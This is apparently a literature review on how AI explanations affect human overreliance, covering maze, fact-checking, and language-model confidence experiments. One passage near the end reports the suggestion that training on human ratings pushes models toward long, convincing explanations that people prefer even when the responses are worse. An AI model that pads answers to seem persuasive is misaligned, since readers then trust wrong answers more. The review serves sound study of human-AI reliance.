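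Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested explanations of the data used to train an AI system, including how its developers had collected the data and what uses they intended. The 32 participants saw summaries or detailed versions, either all at once or in steps.

People who read the detailed versions reported more trust, better understanding and a stronger sense that the system was fair. They also reported a higher mental load. A companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), describes this load as moderate, at an average of 3.5 out of 7. Participants still preferred the detailed versions. Revealing the information in steps did not effectively reduce the load, but it did make people feel they had learned more.

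A page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), describes revealing detail in steps as the best of the four designs, with a load close to that of the summaries, and reports that users preferred summaries. The abstract of the published paper contradicts both points and is more reliable.

According to the website, each person saw only one of the four designs, which would put about eight people in each group. Comparing the 16 people who saw details with the 16 who saw summaries would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. The claim that steps help more with detailed explanations than with summaries is harder to test because it concerns a difference between two differences. That difference would have to be about two standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.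 If participants actually saw several designs, as their stated preferences suggest, the comparisons would be more precise.

With eight people in each group, estimates that reach significance would also tend to be too high. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of revealing detail in steps on mental load would extend about 0.7 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so there could still be a worthwhile reduction.

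Participants assessed an AI system but made no consequential decisions with it, so even a larger sample would have measured only their impressions, not reliance or joint performance. Anik and Bunt tried to test actual understanding by scoring the accuracy of participants' criticisms of the system, but they consider this a weak measure because people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. They also noticed that people skipped parts of the detailed explanations, and they point out that such readers may feel they understand a system better than they do.

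## Maze puzzles: the cost of checking an explanation

People who barely glance at an AI's reasons may think reading them is not worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues develop this idea into a theory in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A person who receives an AI's answer can solve the problem alone, check the answer, or accept it unchecked. In their theory, people weigh the effort of each option against the reward for being right, often unconsciously, and choose whichever seems most worthwhile.

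An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easy compared with the alternatives. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments rarely met this condition. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient takes about as much work as estimating the calories in the whole meal. They also cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In this account, unlike in information overload, people may be able to use a long explanation but decide not to.

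### Why mazes?

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The researchers could make the task harder by enlarging the grid from 10×10 (easy) to 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). Separately, they could make the explanation harder to use by changing how they presented the same route. One version highlighted the AI's path on the maze, and another listed each step as a word ("left, up, right, up"). Mazes require no expertise. With four exits, a person who guesses at random matches a wrong AI only 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes/no question.

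The simulated AI was right on 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Its path was valid when its answer was right and went through a wall when its answer was wrong, so anyone who traced the whole path could catch a mistake. Few real systems produce explanations that reveal errors this reliably. Participants first practised with the AI and received feedback, which gave them a chance to learn what its mistakes looked like.

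### Harder mazes, harder explanations and higher pay

The published paper shows most overreliance rates only in charts. However, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on some of the same experiments, gives statistical coefficients that can be converted into approximate rates. The table combines these rates with differences reported in the published paper. All figures except the observed 0% are estimates for a typical person and maze, and averages across all participants would be less extreme.

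| Shown with the AI's answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | under 1% | 20% | 67% |
| Highlighted path | under 1% | 9% | 27% |
| Written directions | | | 65% |
| Path that stops at the wall | | | 7% |
| Path that turns blue after the wall | | | 0% |

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw the highlighted path. Within each group, 85 people did easy and medium mazes and 85 did hard ones. On hard mazes, showing the path reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer to less than a fifth of what they were without it, and in an exploratory analysis people who saw the path were also more accurate. On medium mazes, the estimated odds were also lower with the path, but the 95% interval ran from a slight increase to an eightfold reduction.

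The researchers predicted that the path would make no difference on easy mazes, and they count this prediction as confirmed. But they had kept only easy mazes that all six of their test solvers got right, and people almost never accepted a wrong answer on them, so there was hardly any overreliance for an explanation to reduce. This null result is therefore weak support for the theory, and it doesn't reproduce earlier experiments in which people accepted many wrong answers and explanations failed to help.

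**Study 2** added 170 people who received written directions and compared them with the 170 from Study 1 who saw the path. Overreliance was higher with the directions on medium and hard mazes, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between the directions and no explanation. The directions contained the same route as the path, so the result depends on how hard the information was to use rather than how much there was. On medium mazes, the coefficients imply overreliance rates of about 15% with directions and 3% with the path. The 3% comes from the same people as the 9% in the table but from a different statistical model, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

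Study 3 made mistakes easier to spot on hard mazes. For 16 new participants, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued past the wall in blue. The researchers compared both groups with 255 people from the first two studies, so this was not a fully randomised experiment. None of the people who saw the blue section accepted a wrong answer, but they faced only about 45 wrong answers in total, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

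The path that stopped at the wall showed less than the full path but was at least as effective, by the best estimate. A shorter explanation can be better if the omitted part would have hidden the mistake. But both designs required software that knew where the path broke the rules. A system with that knowledge could withhold the answer, so the blue section works more like an error alarm than an explanation.

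**Study 4** tested the theory's prediction about rewards with 114 people on hard mazes, half of them with the highlighted path. Each correct answer earned 1 cent in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. The higher rate cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 60%. Someone who would accept half of the wrong answers at 1 cent would therefore accept about 28% at 50 cents. The path again reduced overreliance substantially. The researchers don't report whether higher pay made people check the path more carefully or solve more mazes themselves. Seeing both rates may have made the low one feel especially unrewarding.

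In the first three studies, participants received a flat $4, so they had no financial reason to check anything. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and people may be less willing to check explanations in duller work.

In two earlier tests of the theory, people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, with or without the AI's answer highlighted. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the results. They concluded that five paragraphs had been too easy to skim, and revised their hypotheses. The maze results therefore come from a task chosen to suit the theory, after a more ordinary reading task had not supported it.

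### Putting a price on an explanation

A theory about costs can explain almost any result if researchers estimate the costs only after seeing what people did. For instance, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in the 2021 study of reviews and LSAT questions because the reviews were too easy and the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. Their fifth study offers a way to measure an explanation's value separately.

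The study adapts *cognitive effort discounting*, a method for measuring how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort. After practising with the AI, participants chose between a harder way of working without the explanation, which always paid 100 credits for a correct answer, and working with it, which paid 50 credits at first. Choosing the explanation was supposed to lower the next offer for it, and refusing it raised the offer. After five choices, the offer should be close to the amount at which the person finds both options equally attractive. Someone who is indifferent between 100 credits without the explanation and 75 with it is willing to give up 25 credits to have it.

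The study had 76 participants. Half priced highlighted paths and written directions on medium mazes, and half priced highlighted paths on medium and easy mazes. The coefficients in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* give these average prices:

| Explanation and maze | Price in credits | Price in money |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path, medium maze (first group) | 25.4 | 2.5 cents |
| Written directions, medium maze | 6.7 | 0.7 cents |
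| Highlighted path, medium maze (second group) | 27.1 | 2.7 cents |
| Highlighted path, easy maze | 10.3 | 0.5 cents |

As the theory predicts, people paid more for the explanation that was easier to use and for help with the harder maze. But the paper is unclear about what they were paying for. It describes the 100-credit option in one place as working alone and in another as working with the AI's answer but no explanation. The price covers both the answer and the explanation under the first description, but only the explanation under the second.

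The printed formula for the offers also has a problem. If someone chooses the explanation twice in a row at the start, the offer falls from 50 to 25 but then rises to 37.5. If the experiment used this formula, no price could exceed about 67 credits, which would understate the explanation's value to the people who wanted it most.

Participants valued the highlighted path on medium mazes, even though Study 1 had not clearly shown that it reduced overreliance there. They may have been paying mainly for convenience, so a high price also doesn't show that an explanation helps people catch mistakes.

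### A longer explanation that nobody checks

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who have the same three options. They can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking it, or spend effort to check it. A small invented example shows how a longer explanation can backfire when users have these options.

Suppose a person earns 30 cents for a correct yes/no decision and values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking a short explanation takes 6 seconds and reveals half of the AI's mistakes. Checking a longer one takes 24 seconds and reveals 90% of them. Neither explanation leads the person to reject a correct answer.

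| Option | Time | Accuracy | Expected pay | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 0 s | 80% | 24.0¢ | 0¢ | 24.0¢ |
| Solve alone | 60 s | 90% | 27.0¢ | 20¢ | 7.0¢ |
| Check the short explanation | 6 s | 90% | 27.0¢ | 2¢ | 25.0¢ |
| Check the longer explanation | 24 s | 98% | 29.4¢ | 8¢ | 21.4¢ |

With the short explanation, checking is the best option and joint accuracy is 90%. If the designer replaces it with the longer one, the person does better to accept the AI's answer without checking, and joint accuracy falls to 80%. The longer explanation contains more useful information, but checking it takes 8 cents' worth of time and adds only 5.4 cents of expected pay.

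Higher stakes reverse the result. If a right answer earns a dollar, checking the longer explanation is worth 90 cents, compared with 88 for checking the short one and 80 for accepting the answer unchecked. Accuracy then rises to 98%. If the person could solve the problem alone in three seconds without error, they would do so at either rate of pay, and neither explanation would matter.

### Which explanations let people check the answer?

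The example applies only when checking an explanation can expose mistakes, and many explanations don't allow such a check. Fok and Weld argue that this is why explanations rarely produce complementary performance. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to verify. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match can take an extremely long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

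A reader can check a maze path by tracing it by eye. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, no matter how the AI found it. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, how faithfully an explanation describes the AI's reasoning matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer.

Unlike a route through a maze, a list of feature weights lets a reader check the model's arithmetic but not its answer. In the house-price experiments, a reader could confirm that three bathrooms at $350,000 each added $1,050,000 to the prediction, but not whether the apartment was worth the predicted price, because nothing on the screen showed what buyers would pay for a third bathroom. The two weights were much shorter than a route through a large maze, so brevity alone doesn't make an explanation checkable.

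Weights can still reveal a flaw in the model's reasoning, but Fok and Weld point out that an AI may give a wrong answer for a plausible reason, or reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In some tasks, even a perfect explanation could not verify the answer. For example, one loan applicant may repay while another with an identical file defaults.

For this reason, they also object to the usual definition of overreliance, which depends on whether the AI was wrong. They would instead ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew. By that standard, accepting an unexplained answer to a 50×50 maze may often be sensible, even though it counts as overreliance in the maze experiments whenever the AI is wrong.

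If people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI can help. They accept its right answers and solve the remaining problems themselves, so joint accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the person's accuracy on the rest. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises an 80% accurate person to 82%. With the maze AI's accuracy of 80% and people's accuracy of 83.5% in the pilots, the formula gives about 97%.

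The maze experiments show that a checkable explanation can reduce overreliance and probably improve accuracy, but they do not show that people reached anything like this level. Fok and Weld count them as a case of complementary performance, but the maze paper compares participants' accuracy only with that of people who saw the AI's answer alone. No group solved the test mazes without AI.

Checkability is also a matter of degree. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of a maze path might be enough to help. Consistent with this, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced overreliance, though less than full ones did. Fok and Weld also expect one highlighted path to be of little use if the question is which of three exits is closest, because the reader would need to compare the shortest paths to all three. In that case, a longer explanation would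 be better because the extra paths make the answer checkable.

Their argument also helps explain an experiment that found the opposite pattern to the mazes. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies with help from an AI. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The highlights reduced agreement with wrong answers on easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder (p = 0.039 for the change).

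The two studies made their tasks difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more work to solve than a small one, but it has a clear answer, and showing the path removes most of that work. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it could fit several professions, and highlighting words doesn't show which one is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use such highlights to catch a mistake only when they already have a good idea of the answer.

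Their evidence is only suggestive. It rests on 14 biographies that the AI misclassified, and the corresponding change in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). When they grouped the biographies by difficulty and compared people's answers with those given without AI, the highlights made no significant difference in any group.

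## Fact-checking: more explanation, other explanation, or evidence

A fact-checking system can explain why it rated a claim false, and it can also show the documents behind the rating so that readers can check the claim themselves. Experiments on fact-checking can therefore compare telling people more about the AI with giving them evidence to check its answer against.

### More detail about the AI

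Linder, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) directly varied the amount of explanation in *How level of explanation detail affects human performance in interpretable intelligent systems*. Participants judged news statements with an AI's help and also learned to predict the AI's output. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, describe that study's explanations as based on examples and attributes of the input. They report that more detail helped people understand the system but took more of their time and attention. Joint performance does not seem to have improved. *Show me the evidence* cites the experiment as evidence that such explanations had little effect on how well people judged claims.

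A related experiment by some of the same researchers suggests how explanations can inform people about an AI without making them more accurate. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave people a queue of news headlines, half of them false, and asked each person to share 12 that they believed. One group worked without the AI. Another could click to see the prediction and confidence of an AI that was right on three of every four headlines. Three more groups could also see explanations. One saw a heatmap of the words that had most influenced the prediction, another saw how much each related article and its source had influenced it, and the third saw both.

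When people saw both kinds of explanation, 75.1% of the stories they shared were true, compared with 68.4% for people working alone (p = 0.050). That is less than one extra true story out of 12, and the explanations did not significantly improve on the AI's prediction alone.

For the last four headlines, participants guessed the AI's prediction before seeing it. People who saw both kinds of explanation guessed right 62.2% of the time, compared with 54.7% for people who saw only the heatmap (p = 0.017), but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no explanation. Many could still describe how the AI worked. When asked about its reasoning, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of people who saw no explanation. Knowing which inputs a system uses is apparently not enough to predict its answers. One participant who had twice felt sure they understood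 the AI guessed only about one of its last four predictions correctly.

Mohseni and colleagues' figures suggest that people trusted the AI too little, although the paper concludes that explanations helped them avoid trusting it too much. Every group underestimated the AI's accuracy, and the heatmap group did so most, estimating 45.6% when the actual figure was 75%. That group also agreed with the AI on only 51% of the stories they shared or reported, compared with about 70% in the other groups. But this measure counts only stories for which people had inspected the AI's prediction, so some of the difference may be because the heatmap group inspected predictions less often.

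### Passages, explanations or both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with evidence. Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia. The claims came from a game in which people wrote statements to fool other players, so they were hard to judge. Sixteen people saw only the claims, and the other four groups of 16 had different kinds of help:

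- the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each
- a short ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
- the paragraphs together with the single explanation

The model was GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of ChatGPT. It wrote its explanations after receiving the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by whether that verdict was right. The last two overall figures are estimates from the split results.

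| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

Passages and explanations improved overall accuracy by similar amounts. With 16 people per group, however, the difference could plausibly be as large as 7 points in favour of the passages or 9 in favour of the explanation. People were much faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. No group did better than the AI alone, so the experiment shows augmentation but not complementary performance.

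The totals are similar, but the mistakes differ. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, less often than people who guessed from the claim alone. This drop is only about 1.7 standard errors, based on the published averages, so it is less certain than it looks. The 19-point gap between the explanation and the passages is somewhat more certain, at about 2.2 standard errors.

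However, part of that gap may come from the verdict rather than the reasons. The explanation included a verdict on whether the claim was true, while people who read the passages had to decide for themselves. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Showing people arguments on both sides also avoided giving them a single verdict. This raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI's usual explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 when that explanation was right. Because the AI was right far more often, people probably did worse overall. About 42% of the reasons they gave for their decisions were about which argument was stronger, which is a poor test when a model can argue well for a false claim. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim presented this ranking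 as a fact from Wikipedia, while its argument against gave the correct ranking, fifth. Without the source, a reader could see that the arguments conflicted but couldn't tell which to believe.

Adding passages to an explanation gave people a source to check. Accuracy rose from 35% to 43% when the AI was wrong and did not change when it was right. The increase was not significant (p = 0.15), although the paper's introduction says that combining explanations with passages significantly reduced overreliance. People also took 1.7 minutes longer per claim when passages were added.

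People who had both the explanation and the passages did use the passages. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% of the reasons they gave relied on the passages. People with only the explanation had to find faults within it, and about 41% of their successful rejections came from noticing that it contradicted itself. For instance, one explanation called a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts false, then stated that he had died there.

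The passages contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims. When evidence was missing, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people who relied on the passages also did worse. Evidence from the same search that informed the AI is therefore only a partly independent check, because a failed search can mislead both the AI and the person checking it.

### Evidence one click away

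*Show me the evidence* varied the explanation participants were given and let them open two evidence documents using buttons on every screen. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and a certainty score. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that can run on a local computer.

One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, and another read why it was certain or uncertain. The researchers made these two explanations equally long for each claim. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score. In one example, the AI rated the claim that a windmill can never generate the energy used to build it as "false" with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation was that the claim distorted a quotation, which actually said that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy within three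 years. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases in the evidence that matched or contradicted the claim and described how each had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.

Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers had first tried a true-or-false question, but people in early sessions often read the evidence and ignored the AI. This suggests that people with good evidence at hand may have little use for an AI's verdict or its reasons.

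| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened every evidence document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions in which people reported using evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
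| Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

The explanations made no significant difference to reliance or confidence. Each group made good decisions on 68% to 70% of the claims, where a good decision means using a right prediction or declining a wrong one. This measure differs from the usual joint accuracy because someone who asks for more research has not yet given an answer. The experiment could reliably detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones.

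Across the three groups, 64% of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier experiments that linked to outside web pages, people followed links only 10% to 28% of the time. Having the text on the same screen probably helped. The fact-checking task may also have helped, because it gave people a reason to look.

People with an explanation opened fewer documents but were about as good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The nurse-scheduling researchers suspected that explanations were replacing checks. That may have happened here too, but without an obvious loss of accuracy. This could be partly because both kinds of explanation quoted the evidence, so a reader might need to open only one document to verify a point.

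The uncertainty explanations were unlikely to help. The study balanced right and wrong predictions across high and low certainty, so participants could not use the certainty score to tell whether a prediction was right. They still used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Some also found the explanations confusing, understandably, since a single document could count both for and against the same verdict.

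The researchers conclude that access to evidence has "powerful effects" on decision support, but every group had the evidence, so the study cannot show whether having it improved people's decisions. People wanted the documents and reported using them more than anything else. Even with the evidence available, they used more than a third of the wrong predictions.

People who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). The paper also reports that trust correlated positively with following the AI's advice overall, but negatively within each of the three groups. Average trust was almost the same in all three groups, so these figures are very unlikely all to be right, and the overall correlation needs checking against the data.

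The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants also took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A false document full of numbers might therefore have persuaded them, so readers who check an explanation against a document still need some reason to believe the document.

### Journalists and lay readers

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations made a fact-checking system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance. Schmitt and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the same test statistics for the clarity and usefulness ratings, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment and should count only once as evidence.

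The 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rated eight news articles for truthfulness, first alone and then with a simulated AI's rating. One version of the AI showed only its rating. Another highlighted emotional language and passages relevant to the article's truthfulness, and added a readability score. The third gave a written explanation based on the work of human fact-checkers, so it was better than what many automatic systems might produce.

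| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI | 75% | |

Crowdworkers and the AI did better together than either did alone. But the researchers had put the AI's two mistakes on articles that were clearly true or clearly false, to make them easier to catch. Real systems may fail on articles that people also find hard. Journalists already did well without the AI and gained almost nothing from it. They were also less inclined than crowdworkers to follow its two wrong ratings.

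The 2024 paper concludes that written explanations helped crowdworkers, bringing them nearly to the journalists' level, but the main comparison behind this conclusion is weak. Journalists did significantly better than crowdworkers when both saw highlights (p = 0.02), but not when both saw written explanations (p = 0.32). Only nine journalists saw the highlights and ten saw the written explanations, so the second comparison could easily have missed a real difference. It also doesn't show that crowdworkers did better with written explanations than with the rating alone, which would require comparing those two groups of crowdworkers.

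The 2025 paper is more cautious. Among both crowdworkers and journalists, written explanations were associated with higher median accuracy but also with more varied results. The researchers suggest that the text left more room for individual interpretation. If so, an average could hide that the explanations helped some people and misled others.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were much more consistent than the accuracy results. Crowdworkers found both kinds of explanation significantly more useful and understandable than the AI's rating alone, and trusted the AI more when they saw them. About 20% of people who saw only the rating asked for more information on how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% of those who saw highlights and 8% of those who saw text. Explanations therefore gave people information they wanted, but did not reliably make them more accurate.

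When asked how they usually judge whether an article is reliable, about 69% of participants mentioned the reputation of its source. Participants also wanted links to the original article, references for its claims and a second source to compare. Much of this was evidence about the article, which no explanation of the AI's reasoning would have provided.

### The same answer with a passage or a justification

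In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided two problems in the earlier comparisons by showing everyone the AI's answer, unlike in the 2023 experiment, and giving each group different material for checking it, unlike in *Show me the evidence*. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs most similar to the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

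People given the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the whole article, and faster. People given the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer mistakes. This is the clearest evidence that a passage can help people find errors better than an explanation does, since the presence of an answer cannot account for the difference.

However, the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. Asking the model whether the article supported the answer might have produced more useful explanations. The result is therefore stronger evidence against asking a model to justify a given answer than against explanations in general.

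Some answers are also harder to check against a short passage. If an AI gives Alberta as the location of a study, one sentence placing it in Scotland is enough to show the mistake. But one wrong answer listed three recommended actions: feeding stations, restrictions on hunting permits and a public education campaign. A paragraph that mentions only the feeding doesn't rule out the other two, so the reader may need to search the whole article. Irons and colleagues found early signs that explanations caused more inappropriate reliance when answers were complex, and suggest giving people the full source for such answers. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because a longer document can be worth reading when the reader has to establish that something is missing.

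People thus caught more mistakes with checkable evidence than with explanations, but the experiments do not show that evidence improves overall accuracy more. Which works better overall depends partly on how often the AI is right. In the 2023 results, replacing passages with an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other systems, the explanation would give higher overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time, and it would also save time. A lawyer checking extracted facts might still prefer the passages, because one missed error could be worse than spending several minutes reading.

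## Longer and shorter explanations from language models

A language model can justify the same answer in ten words or a hundred, so researchers can vary the amount of explanation by changing the prompt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in experiments with 301 people. They asked participants how likely each answer was to be right, rather than recording whether they accepted it. A longer explanation might raise these estimates for every answer, or raise them for right answers and lower them for wrong ones. Only the second effect would help people decide when to rely on the model.

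### The model's confidence and the reader's

Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being right, but did not show it to participants. They chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. On a larger sample of trivia questions not selected by confidence, GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time.

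*Calibration error* measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and added up, over all bins,

(share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share of its answers that were right|.

If readers rate every answer 90% likely to be right and only 60% are right, their error is 0.30. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' error and the model's.

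The researchers measured discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's score and the readers'.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
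| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

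With ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed little of it to readers. The calibration gap was about as large for the exam questions, where readers mostly overestimated the models, but only 0.02 for the trivia, so the evidence for a large calibration gap comes from the two oldest models.

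All three models are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which would reduce overconfidence even if readers were no better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

### Nine words, thirty or a hundred

In the experiments on length, 179 people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. It then gave no reasons (a median of nine words in total), a short explanation (24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

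People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and even more confident in answers with a long one. The *Bayes factor*, a measure of the strength of evidence, is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. It was over 100 for the first comparison and 25 for the second. Stated certainty also had a strong effect, with factors over 100 for each step from "not sure" to "sure".

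Longer explanations did not improve discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference. If a longer text adds ten points to people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, the answers stay in the same order when ranked by confidence, so discrimination doesn't change.

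Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of correctness. The data fit this conclusion, but the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the added reasons.

The extra reasons were also unlikely to be informative. The researchers varied the stated certainty independently of the model's real confidence, so a model might have to write a paragraph explaining why it was unsure of an answer it had given a 95% probability. In one short text, about two carts that collide and stick together, the model wrote that it was not sure of the right answer and then endorsed a different one. The result shows that longer text did not help when it was written to a prescribed level of certainty. It is weaker evidence about longer versions of ordinary explanations,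 although readers of ordinary explanations discriminated only slightly better, at about 0.59 to 0.60.

Developers train models on human ratings of their responses, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this favours long, convincing explanations because people like detail. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two responses they found more trustworthy. Many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

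### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model wrote "not sure" only when its confidence was low. They did this by reanalyzing data from the length experiments, not by building such a system. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was at most 65%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

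As the table shows, the matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap and reduced calibration error for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to test the method, which makes it look better than it would on new questions. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still higher than the 0.589 with ordinary explanations.

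An additional experiment with 81 people helps separate the effect of stated certainty from that of content. The models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, in some cases changing little more than the opening words. Matching the wording to the model's confidence produced similar improvements, with discrimination scores of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2. A few words about certainty therefore helped readers more than a hundred words of reasons, when those few words matched the model's actual confidence. This resembles the 2021 finding that people did as well with a confidence score alone as with a score and reasons.

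Better judgements about the model did not lead to better decisions. Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Such wording could be more useful to people who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

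### Reading a paragraph and hearing one

A longer explanation is more useful when it contains facts the reader lacks. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), 525 crowdworkers judged a system's answers to questions people had typed into Google. The system took its answers from Wikipedia and was right half the time. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer did not affect their pay.

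Some workers heard the answers and others read them. The explanation was either the sentence that contained the answer or the whole paragraph around it, so the two differed in length but not in type or source. A third version, used only for workers who heard the answers, was a single sentence. The researchers wrote it to include extra facts from the paragraph while taking as long to say as the original sentence. Every version with an explanation also gave the system's confidence and the article's title.

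| What came with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | |
| Confidence | 68.1% | |
| Confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and packed sentence | 71.3% | |

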